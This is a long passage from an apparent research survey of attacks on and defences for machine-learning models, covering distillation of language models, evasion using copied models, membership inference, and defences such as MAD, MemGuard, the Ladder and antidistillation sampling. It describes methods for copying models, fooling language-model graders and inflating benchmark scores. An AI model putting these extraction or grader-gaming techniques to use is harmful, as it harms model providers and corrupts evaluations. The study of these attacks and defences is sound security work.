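Someone can imitate a competitor's language model without its weights by using distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but an outsider can also do it through an ordinary paid interface, by sending the teacher many prompts, recording the replies and training the student to reply in the same way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attempts to copy a model's general abilities from attempts to copy one particular skill.

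Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model with billions of them. The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer, which cannot answer a question by itself, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they cite it as a sign that outsiders can steal a commercial model's capabilities at modest cost.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide this text or show only a summary. The full reasoning would be valuable for training a student model, but hiding it does not prevent distillation. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and any summary. Students trained on the reconstructions did better in maths, science and coding than students trained on other models' answers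 and summaries. The method worked even when the teacher was stronger than the model that reconstructed its reasoning.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second stage of training, in which the student makes its own attempts and receives rewards for good ones. After this stage, students trained on expanded summaries performed about as well as students trained on the teacher's full reasoning. The second stage alone might have made the two groups perform alike, so the result does not prove that summaries contain nearly as much information as full reasoning. The students also had at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately left out the providers' most capable models.

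As of 2026, an outsider can use a teacher model's answers to make a small student model noticeably better at certain tasks. The experiments do not show that this could reproduce one of the best current models, although Anthropic has accused several competitors of large-scale distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) says that defences are still at an early stage and warns that many tests ignore attackers who choose their queries strategically.

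Distillation also tends to aim at accuracy, which limits its use for gaming. Someone who wants to fool a language-model grader needs a student that makes the same mistakes as the grader, such as giving marks for the words "Thought process:". A student that a developer has trained to solve maths problems correctly may not share that weakness.

### Whether a copy makes evasion easier

Copies can help produce inputs that fool the original, as Papernot and colleagues showed with MetaMind's digit classifier. Jagielski and colleagues fooled their small neural networks every time with images prepared on nearly exact copies. But neither result measures how much the copying contributed, because manipulated inputs often transfer between models trained on similar data, even if neither model has learned from the other's answers. To measure that, researchers would have to compare attacks that use a copy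 with attacks that use an independent model, or with a direct search that uses the same number of queries.

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) copied four classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released to the public. Two judged whether a review was favourable, and the other two sorted texts by topic. The researchers copied each classifier by having it label other reviews or news articles, which would have cost between $7 and $520 per classifier at Google's prices for similar services. They then used each copy to find the words that most affected its decision and put typing errors into them. The original classifiers mislabelled between 36% and 65% of the altered texts, compared with 16% to 53% for three other methods of altering texts.

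The comparison by He and colleagues mostly shows that, for someone who already has a copy, their way of choosing and misspelling words works better than the alternatives. It doesn't establish their conclusion that a copy can more than double an attack's success, because they seem to have used the copies to prepare the texts for the other three methods too. The results for those methods change with the number of queries used for copying, which would make no sense if the methods did not use the copy.

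When the researchers used five times as many queries to copy a classifier, the success rate rose by 6 to 12 percentage points on three of the four classifiers and fell by about 1 point on the fourth. A better copy usually helped, but not by much. The researchers also copied a news classifier using models of different sizes.

| Original | Copy | Accuracy of the copy | Altered texts that fooled the original |
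|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| Small | Small | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Large | Small | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Small | Large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

The four copies were almost equally accurate, but the best one for evasion worked far better than the worst. Against either original, the attack worked better when the copy was the same size as the original. An attacker could not have told from accuracy alone which copy would work best.

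*Army of Thieves* (2023) found a similar pattern with images. Copies with a different design from the original were accurate and agreed with it well on ordinary images, but only 52% to 60% of the manipulated images transferred to the original. The paper attributes this to differences in the decision boundaries. It also compared the copies with a ready-made image generator that had learned nothing from the original's answers, and images prepared on the copies fooled the original more often. This comparison is closer to a real test of whether copying helps, but the two attacks also altered images by different methods, which could account for some of the difference.

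Other studies do not settle how much a copy helps with evasion. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) reports that its copies were more useful for evasion than those made by earlier methods, so the method of copying matters. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) notes that transfer attacks on image classifiers often have limited success because the manipulated images fit the attacker's own model too closely.

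Copying a model saves queries only if the attacker uses the copy enough times. Tramèr and colleagues measured this for a different attack, which reconstructs the faces used to train a face-recognition model. Attacking the model directly takes about 20,600 queries per face. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, after which they could reconstruct all 40 faces without any more. Copying therefore takes about twice as many queries for one face, about the same number for two, and about a twentieth as many for 40. The numbers would be different for loan applications, but a broker with hundreds of clients has much more reason to copy a lender's model than a person who needs one loan.

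## Experiments on detecting whether a record was in the training data

The answers that let a broker copy a lender's model can also reveal whose records the lender trained it on. This problem, called membership inference, has its own large experimental literature and shares some methods with evasion and copying.

### Shadow models

A model usually does better on its training records than on new ones, partly because of overfitting, which means it has fitted peculiarities of the training records that don't help with new ones. For *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had Google's prediction service train a model on 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories. The model put 99.9% of those shoppers into the right one of 100 categories, but only about 66% of other shoppers. Models like this also tend to make more confident predictions about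 their training records.

An attacker who sees a model answer confidently on a record doesn't know how confident it would have been without training on that record. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which the attacker builds to behave like the target, using the same service and similar data. Because he trains them himself, he knows which records each one learned from. He queries each shadow model with those records and an equal number of others, labels the answers "in" or "out", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. He then queries the target with the record in question and runs the classifier on the answer.

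The researchers tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. In the median shopper category, 94% of the records that the attack flagged for the Google model were in its training data, compared with 74% for a model trained with Amazon's default settings. An attacker without real purchase histories can search for artificial ones that the target classifies confidently. Precision against the Google model was still about 90% with this method, but the attack found only about half of the members. Each artificial record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 that the researchers made took about 4.7 million.

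The attack worked much less well when the model had fewer categories to choose from.

| Shopper categories | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on other records | Flagged records that were members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

Overfitting and the number of categories rise together here, so the table can't separate their effects. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the leakage, because one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. This attack did about as well as random guessing on tasks with two categories, which is the number a lender has if it only approves or refuses.

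### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a test is run on 1,000 past borrowers and 1,000 people who never borrowed. If it identifies 100 of the borrowers with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, it is right about 1,050 of the 2,000 people, or 52.5%. A second test that is right about each person 60% of the time is more accurate on average, but it flags 600 borrowers and 400 others, with no way to tell them apart. In a town of 100,000 where only 1,000 people have borrowed, the second test would flag 600 borrowers and 39,600 others, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be borrowers.

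Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should fix a very low false-positive rate and report what share of members (records in the training data) a test finds at that rate. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags. They examined a simple attack that flags any record on which the model's error is low. On a standard image classifier, the attack was right 59.4% of the time, but it found practically no members when false positives were held to 0.1%. It was good only at recognising non-members, since a record with a very high error is unlikely to have been in the training data. Low error did not reliably identify members, because an easy picture has a low error whether or not the model learned from it.

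The shadow-model attack has the same weakness. When Carlini and colleagues reran it on the image classifier, it found only 0.3% of members at the 0.1% false-positive rate. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that a plain confidence threshold had come close to the shadow-model attack's accuracy.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues' own attack accounts for how hard each record is to predict. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without. He converts each model's confidence in the correct answer to log-odds, and fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. He then queries the target model on the record and calculates how much more likely its log-odds are under the first curve than under the second.

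Suppose the log-odds that shadow models give an unusual record average 1 when they were trained without it and 3 when they were trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model gives 3.5, the likelihood ratio is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record, the averages might be 5.0 and 5.2, with the same standard deviation. A target answer of 5.5 is more confident, but the ratio is only about 1.08, which is almost no evidence of membership.

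With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 8.4% of the members for a ten-class image classifier and 27.6% for a hundred-class one. If members and non-members are equally common, about 99% of the records flagged for the ten-class model are members, even though the test's average accuracy was only 63.8%. An attacker who can't train new models for each record can use only shadow models that weren't trained on that record, but this finds somewhat fewer members.

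*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says researchers widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates. It also finds that the attack's success is strongly related to the ratio of a model's error on new records to its error on training records. An operator can calculate that ratio without running an attack.

### Membership from decisions alone

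If a model returns only a label, an attacker can estimate its confidence by measuring how much the input must change to flip the label. A flexible model tends to push its decision boundary away from its training records. A past borrower in the training data might stay approved until her card utilisation rises by 25 points, while a very similar applicant who is not in the data is refused after a rise of 15. The attacker can measure these distances with the same boundary searches used for evasion.

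An earlier attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries per record to search for the boundary, according to *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026). Oksuz and colleagues instead use the target's labels to build one copy of it, then measure all the distances on the copy. They tested this on records of places people had visited, hospital stays in Texas, and the purchase histories that Shokri and colleagues used.

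| Data | Training records | Queries to make the copy | Attack accuracy using the copy | Attack accuracy using the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 1,600 | 100,000 | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchases | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Hospital stays | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 76.6% | 81.0% |

A million queries are enough to test only 100 records directly, so copying the model saves queries when the attacker wants to test more than 100. Directly testing all 10,000 members of the purchase data would take 100 million queries. Making the copy with 100,000 queries instead of a million reduced accuracy on the purchase data from 85% to 68%, according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 85% for 100,000 queries as well.

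These results probably overstate the danger to a well-run service. Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted their targets, which were almost perfect on training records but only 54% to 66% accurate on others. They also gave the attacker similar records, about a tenth as many as in the training data. They mostly report average accuracy and AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For hospital stays, the copy remained noticeably worse than the target at low false-positive rates. They also describe their rule as flagging records close to the boundary, which is the reverse of the usual logic, so somebody should check the method independently.

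### Explanations that reveal membership

Lenders often have to tell people why they were refused. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help an attacker identify training records. They found significant leaks from explanations that use the model's gradient to show how strongly each feature affects the output near a particular input. Far from the decision boundary, small changes to the input hardly affect a confident model's output, so the numbers in the explanation are small and similar. An attacker can therefore use one explanation to estimate roughly how far the input is from the boundary, which would otherwise take a long search.

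The same explanation can also help an applicant game the model, because it tells her which feature to change.

### Tests on language models

Developers train language models on very large collections of text and often use each document only about once, so a single document has little effect on the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code.

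Other researchers had reported AUCs of 0.7 or more, but their non-members were documents published after the model's training. Duan and colleagues' best attack on Wikipedia articles had an AUC of 0.579 when members and non-members came from the same period, and 0.796 when the non-members were articles created from August 2023 onwards, over three years after the newest members. An attack can do well on such a comparison just by recognising newer topics and vocabulary. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates explained the whole difference. Das and colleagues later found that classifiers with no access to the language model could beat the published attacks on several of these benchmarks.

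What counts as a member can also be unclear. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in Duan and colleagues' unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred somewhere in the training data. Conversely, the attacks usually treated a training document as a non-member after a single token was replaced, although nearly all of its information remained. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason.

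The five attacks were fairly weak, since none of them used shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 shadow models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, which ran the likelihood-ratio test on models with up to a billion parameters. The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained on each document only once. For one small model, using half the documents twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Each attack used 128 shadow models, and few outsiders could afford to train even one copy of a large commercial model.

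*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence. The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, then repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A coin toss decided which document in each pair went into the training data, so members and non-members differ only by chance and the dispute about dates does not arise. The reference was the institute's original model, trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

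Inserting a document once usually made the model assign it a higher probability, and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. But documents varied so much that the gain rarely showed whether a particular document had been inserted. With one threshold for all documents and 1% false positives, comparing the two models identified 3.8% of members, or 8.8% when the score was adjusted for noise. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted score would be non-members. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs of at most 0.566.

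Some documents were much easier to identify. The comparison found 52% of members among posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, when those posts had their own threshold. It also found 79% of scientific papers that the researchers had inserted eight times, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

Training on a collection of documents is even easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs of documents, a test that wrongly reports training 5% of the time would detect real training 80% of the time. The test would need 87 pairs if the only reference were the published version of the model from before this stage of training. The comparison documents must be of the same kind. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that were not in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

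As of October 2026, an outsider usually can't show that a language model's training data included a particular document if it appeared there only once. The outsider has a much better chance with a collection of documents, or with text that appeared many times, if they have comparable text the model wasn't trained on and a suitable reference model. Banaei and colleagues studied only one fairly small model, and their tests need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't return.

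### What membership inference adds to the concern about gaming

These experiments show that outputs can carry more information than the decision itself, and that even decisions alone can reveal how confident a model is. But learning that a record was in the training data does not tell anyone how to change an input. A broker who confirms that a borrower's file was in the lender's training data still doesn't know how much weight the lender gives to card utilisation. To find out if an application with the same figures would be approved, he can submit one, whether or not the file was in the data.

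The measurements behind a membership test can be more useful than its result to someone who games a predictor for clients. By measuring how far an input is from the decision boundary, he also learns how much a client has to change. He can also use a copy of the model, made to test thousands of records, to prepare applications.

A model can also be easy to copy but reveal little about which records were in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues' copy of an income model on Amazon's service agreed with the original on every input they tested. When Shokri and colleagues tried their membership attack on an income model trained by Google, only 50.3% of the records it flagged were in the training data, no better than guessing. That model was almost equally accurate on training records and new ones, so its outputs revealed little about individuals. A simple scoring rule learned from millions of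 loans may likewise reveal little about past borrowers and still be easy for applicants to learn and game.

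## Experiments on returning less information

Evasion, copying and membership inference all use a predictor's outputs, so an operator can try to hinder all three by returning less. This also withholds useful information from honest users. For example, a refused applicant who wants to know how close she came to approval needs the same score as a broker who wants to work out the formula.

### Rounding the score

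Rounding is the mildest measure. Three exact probabilities were enough to recover the two-feature logistic model. Suppose the lender now rounds them to one decimal place.

| Input | Exact probability | Rounded probability | Log-odds from the rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The observer's estimated weights are now about 0.85 and −1.35 instead of 1 and −1. He thinks the second feature matters about 1.6 times as much as the first, when they matter equally. Both signs are still right, so he knows to raise the first feature and lower the second, and is wrong only about by how much. For example, a client whose second feature is 2 needs 3 on the first to get the loan, but his copy puts the figure at about 4.2. If she follows the copy, she gets the loan but raises her first feature more than she needed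 to.

An observer who knows about the rounding can remove even this error. The lender's answer switches from 0.4 to 0.5 where the true probability is 0.45, so the observer can bisect to find the input where it switches, and he then knows the probability there almost exactly. Three such searches of about ten queries each give him both weights to within half a percent. Rounding has therefore raised the number of queries the attack needs from three to about thirty. With rounding, an honest applicant with a probability of 0.46 is refused but sees 0.5, the same figure as someone who got a loan with 0.54.

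### Returning only the top classes or a label

An operator whose classifier has many classes can return probabilities for only the few most likely ones. This doesn't help a lender that only approves or refuses, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. It also failed to protect OpenAI's language models in early 2024, when customers could push other tokens into the top five.

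The most extreme version returns only a label, without probabilities. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, measured how much this hinders copying. They trained six image classifiers and copied each one with 50,000 queries. In the strongest attack, the copier submitted photographs from an unrelated collection and trained a network on the answers. For a classifier with ten classes of everyday objects, the copy was 78.7% accurate when trained on full probabilities and only 0.2 percentage points less accurate when trained on labels alone. For a classifier of 200 bird species, withholding probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 23.4 points. Probabilities are probably more useful there because they indicate which species look alike.

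When a classifier returns only labels, a birdwatcher no longer learns that another species scored almost as high, and a loan applicant no longer learns how close she came to approval. Anyone who wants only to change a decision can still search along the decision boundary using labels, which in recent image experiments often took fewer than 50 queries.

### Adding noise that misleads a copier

Random noise is a poor defence because an observer can average it out, either by repeating queries or by fitting one formula to many answers. Orekondy and colleagues instead chose noise to disrupt the training of a copied model as much as possible.

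A copier trains a network in small steps, and the direction in which each answer moves the network's weights depends on the probabilities in that answer. The defence, which Orekondy and colleagues call MAD (for "maximizing angular deviation"), alters the probabilities so that the weights move in a direction as far as possible from the one the original probabilities would have produced. The operator doesn't know the copier's network, so it estimates these directions with a network of its own. A network with random, untrained weights worked best.

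Suppose an image classifier gives "dog" 0.6, "wolf" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1. The operator works out which class would mislead the copier most if it were given all the probability, and finds that it is "fox". The operator then moves the true answer towards "fox" until the total absolute change in the probabilities reaches a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.36, the answer becomes 0.48, 0.24 and 0.28, so the label is still "dog". With a budget of 0.9, it becomes 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55, and an honest user gets the wrong label.

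MAD made the copies much less accurate with only a small loss of accuracy for honest users. On handwritten digits, the strongest attack had produced a copy with 99.1% accuracy. MAD reduced this to 69.8%, while the original lost less than one percentage point. On the bird species, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the original lost 2 points. Random noise that had the same effect on the copy reduced the original's accuracy far more.

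The noise slows a copier down more than it misdirects him. When the original model kept its accuracy to within 10%, the noise turned the copier's training steps an average of about 25 degrees off course, even though the operator in this test knew the exact weights of the copier's model. A step that is 25 degrees off still covers about 90% of the intended distance in the right direction.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried to get around their own defence. They queried each image several times, used different network designs and changed the training method, but the most effective attack was to ignore the probabilities and train the copy on labels alone. This could fully restore the copy's accuracy against versions of the defence that never change the label. Against the version that sometimes changes it, the copy of the ten-class object classifier was still 9 percentage points less accurate.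 That remaining protection came from changing labels, which also gives some honest users wrong answers.

It is less clear that MAD would prevent gaming. Orekondy and colleagues measured only the copies' accuracy, but an inaccurate copy can still be good enough to prepare manipulated inputs, as Papernot and colleagues' substitute for MetaMind's digit classifier was. MAD would also have much less scope to alter the output of a lender's yes-or-no model, which is only one number.

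### Adding noise that hides membership

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea against membership inference. The shadow-model attack relies on a classifier that takes the target's probabilities as input. The operator controls those probabilities and can fool this classifier, like any other, by making small, well-chosen changes to its input.

The operator first trains its own membership classifier. For each query, it looks for a small change to the probabilities that makes this classifier give even odds, without changing the predicted label. The operator relies on the same change also misleading the attacker's classifier. It then adds the change with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a budget. If the change alters the probabilities by 0.8 in total and the budget is 0.4, the operator can add it to half of the answers. The operator would have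 to give the same answer whenever someone repeats a query, or the attacker could compare the two versions.

With MemGuard, an honest user always gets the same label as without it, and the operator doesn't have to retrain the model. Jia and colleagues report that on three datasets, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of attacks more than earlier defences with the same average distortion. They also considered an attacker who trains his classifier on manipulated probabilities to make the classifier harder to fool.

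But MemGuard keeps every label the same, so the decision boundary does not move. An attacker can still ignore the probabilities and measure how far each record is from the boundary, as in label-only membership attacks. Average accuracy is also a weak measure of privacy, as Carlini and colleagues showed.

### Rationing feedback with the Ladder

An operator can also answer some queries with no new information, and organisers of machine-learning contests have a reason to do so. Contestants submit predictions for a set of test examples, and the organiser scores them against hidden labels and shows each team's best score on a public leaderboard. Contestants who submit many times can learn about the hidden labels from the scores and climb the leaderboard without improving their model.

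*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way for a contestant to inflate a score on hidden labels. The contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, 1,000 random submissions are enough to make the combined submission look about 61% accurate, although it would be right only half the time on new examples.

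Rounding the scores doesn't stop this attack unless the rounding is coarse. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, rounded scores to 0.00001, while chance alone moves a score on 4,000 examples by nearly 0.01. Blum and Hardt show that the attack works as long as the rounding is no coarser than 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden labels. For 4,000 labels, that limit is about 0.016.

Their alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Let R be the lowest error reported so far and η a fixed step. If a new submission's error is below R − η, the organiser reports it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser reports R again. If η is 0.01 and R is 0.250, a submission with an error of 0.245 leaves R unchanged, while one with an error of 0.232 lowers it to 0.23.

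However many times the contestant submits, the reported error can fall only about 100 times if the step is 0.01. This limits how much she can learn. Blum and Hardt count all the histories of feedback that she could see, and show that there are few enough for the hidden labels to be representative for every submission she might make in any of them. With high probability, the reported figure always stays within

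O((log(kn)/n)^(1/3))

of the true error of the best submission so far, where k is the number of submissions. If the organiser reports every score, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). With 4,000 hidden labels, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the Ladder's limit by about 13%, while √k grows more than thirtyfold. No method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n), and Blum and Hardt left open whether anything can close the gap between the two limits.

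They also give a version that sets the step automatically, by requiring an improvement of about one standard error over the previous best. In their simulations it withstood the voting attack, even after they adapted the attack to it. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. Among 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight would beat all the earlier ones on average, so the attack has few submissions to combine by voting.

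The Ladder does little harm to honest contestants. Blum and Hardt used it to recompute the leaderboard for a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. Only a few places changed among the top ten, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Hardly anyone had overfitted to the leaderboard in that contest, so the evidence that the Ladder protects against attack comes from the theorem and the simulations.

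Contestants can weaken the protection by opening more accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In contests to predict a quantity instead of a category, the best score itself can reveal too much. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) proposes reporting an estimate from a random resample of the hidden data instead.

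The protection also weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores. Language-model benchmarks often cover many tasks, and a model can be the best under some weighting of the tasks without being the best overall. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of test examples needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k. They then attacked copies of four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their submissions were rules that sent each question to one of two language models, initially at random. The attack produced a false winner if its final rule came first on the test questions but not on a separate set.

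| Benchmark | False winners when only records in the overall score appear | False winners when task scores appear |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |

The right-hand column gives results for a leaderboard that showed a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission was at least as good on every task. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often the problem arises in normal development.

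Rationing scores works for a contest because a contestant whose new entry is no better than her last doesn't need its exact score. A lender could similarly limit what its online calculator returns, but it has to decide every real application, and applicants can learn something about its model from each decision.

### Making a language model's answers harder to learn from

Providers of language models can't return just a label, because customers pay for the text. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the text so that a student model trained on it learns less. Each time the provider's model picks a token, the method raises the probability of tokens that would make a student trained on them perform worse.

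To find those tokens, the provider uses a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts its weights slightly in the direction that most increases its errors on, for example, maths problems. A token that the worsened copy finds more likely than the original proxy does is a harmful one, because a student that learns to produce it moves towards the worsened copy. Let Δ be the difference between the two log-probabilities, divided by the size of the shift. The provider then draws each token with a probability proportional to

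p^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ),

where p is the teacher's own probability, τ is the usual setting for randomness (the temperature) and λ controls the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, so the teacher now slightly prefers the token it thought less likely.

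Honest users get those tokens too. In one test by Savani and colleagues, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems when training on its reasoning made students worse. When the researchers raised the temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before students did that badly. The defence therefore preserves much more of the teacher's accuracy than added randomness does, but few customers would accept the drop in quality.

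Copiers who adapted to the defence recovered most of what it took away. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* repeated the experiment on school maths problems with the same models. The altered text often contained repetitive passages, and deleting them made the training data useful again. At the three weakest settings tested, a copier who made twice as many queries as there were problems, asking again after wrong answers, lost almost nothing to the defence. Honest customers would also have to ask again after wrong answers, so a query limit strict enough to stop the copier would hurt them too.

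The copier did better still when the provider let him choose how the reply began. Starting every reply with one ordinary word added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy. With enough queries, the student then did nearly as well at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Some providers, including DeepSeek, let users choose how a reply begins, but Anthropic removed this feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

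*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested whether the defence still works when the copier goes on to train the student by rewarding correct answers. The researchers applied the defence at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. After the extra training, students of the first two teachers did almost as well as students of an unaltered one. Only the third strength did lasting damage to the student, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to be useful. The student had half a billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently.

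Replacing a model's visible reasoning with a summary harms customers less, but a copier can use another model to expand the summary into full reasoning. A weak off-the-shelf model could do this without training for the task. Summaries still have other uses, such as keeping memorised passwords out of the output. The researchers doubt that any defence applied to single answers can do much better. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier who wants to train on it, so removing some of them harms both.

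They make an exception for narrow subjects where a provider is willing to refuse to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not answer certain cybersecurity questions, and the company reported that this frustrated a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that area. Customers with legitimate security questions also lose those answers.

### Explanations as an extra output

An explanation can reveal more than the score it explains, especially if it gives the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For the logistic model, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the weights. At the input (1, 0), the lender returns a probability of 0.5 and a gradient of (0.25, −0.25). The observer divides the gradient by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to get the weights, 1 and −1. The log-odds are 0 at this point, so the intercept must be −1. He has recovered the whole model with one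 query, and one would still be enough with 100 features, whereas he would need 101 if he saw only probabilities.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this to neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They prove that an observer who sees gradients can learn a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, using a number of queries that depends on the number of neurons but not on the number of features. In their experiments, reconstructing a model took orders of magnitude fewer queries with gradients than with predictions alone.

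A lender can instead explain its rule by publishing some past applications and their results. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (2022) attributes gaming to cases close to the decision boundary. It looks for sets of examples that reveal as much as possible about the rule while leaving people unsure about those cases. It checks for this uncertainty by testing whether the models that fit all the published examples still give different results near the boundary.

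In the example with a bar at 70, the lender might publish refusals up to a score of 62 and approvals from 75 upwards. Any bar between the two would fit, so an applicant with a score of 66 can't tell how far she has to go. But some of the applicants facing this uncertainty are qualified. Suppose that applicants aim for 75 to be safe, and can raise their scores by at most 10 points. Those who start between 60 and 65 can't reach 75 and give up, although they could have reached 70. The lender wrongly refuses 5% of all applicants, or one in eight of the qualified ones. The method also depends on people learning only from the published examples. An online calculator that returned decisions would let anyone find the bar in a few queries.

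### Legal duties to explain

EU data protection law limits how much a lender can hide, because it gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

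The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender might tell the applicant with 60% card utilisation that it would have approved her at 40%. From that alone, she could work out how much to borrow from her brother. A broker would also learn one exact point on the decision boundary from each client who asks.

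A company can still invoke trade secrets, but it can't decide for itself that they outweigh the person's rights. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

US law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. But under the official commentary on the rule, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The commentary also says that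 giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

A US notice could therefore list card utilisation as a reason for the refusal but omit that 40% would have been enough. The applicant can guess that lower utilisation would help, and she might pay off debt from her wages, which would make her a safer borrower. Or she might borrow from her brother and, not knowing the threshold, take more than the $2,000 she needs.

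## Experiments on weakening the effect of inputs on outputs

An operator can still return full answers but change how they depend on the input, by adding noise to each input, training the model to withstand manipulation, or dropping a feature. Some of these measures reduce what an applicant gains by changing her input, while others only make the gain harder to measure.

### Noise that biases a copied formula

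When a lender adds random noise to its scores, an observer can average the noise away. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, shows that noise in the inputs can mislead him however many queries he sends, provided that it depends on the input. In the simplest version, the service replaces an input x with

(1 + γ)x + γλε,

where ε is a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator keeps γ and λ secret. The second term averages out over many queries, but the first doesn't. If the original formula multiplies x by β, the observer's estimate settles at (1 + γ)β.
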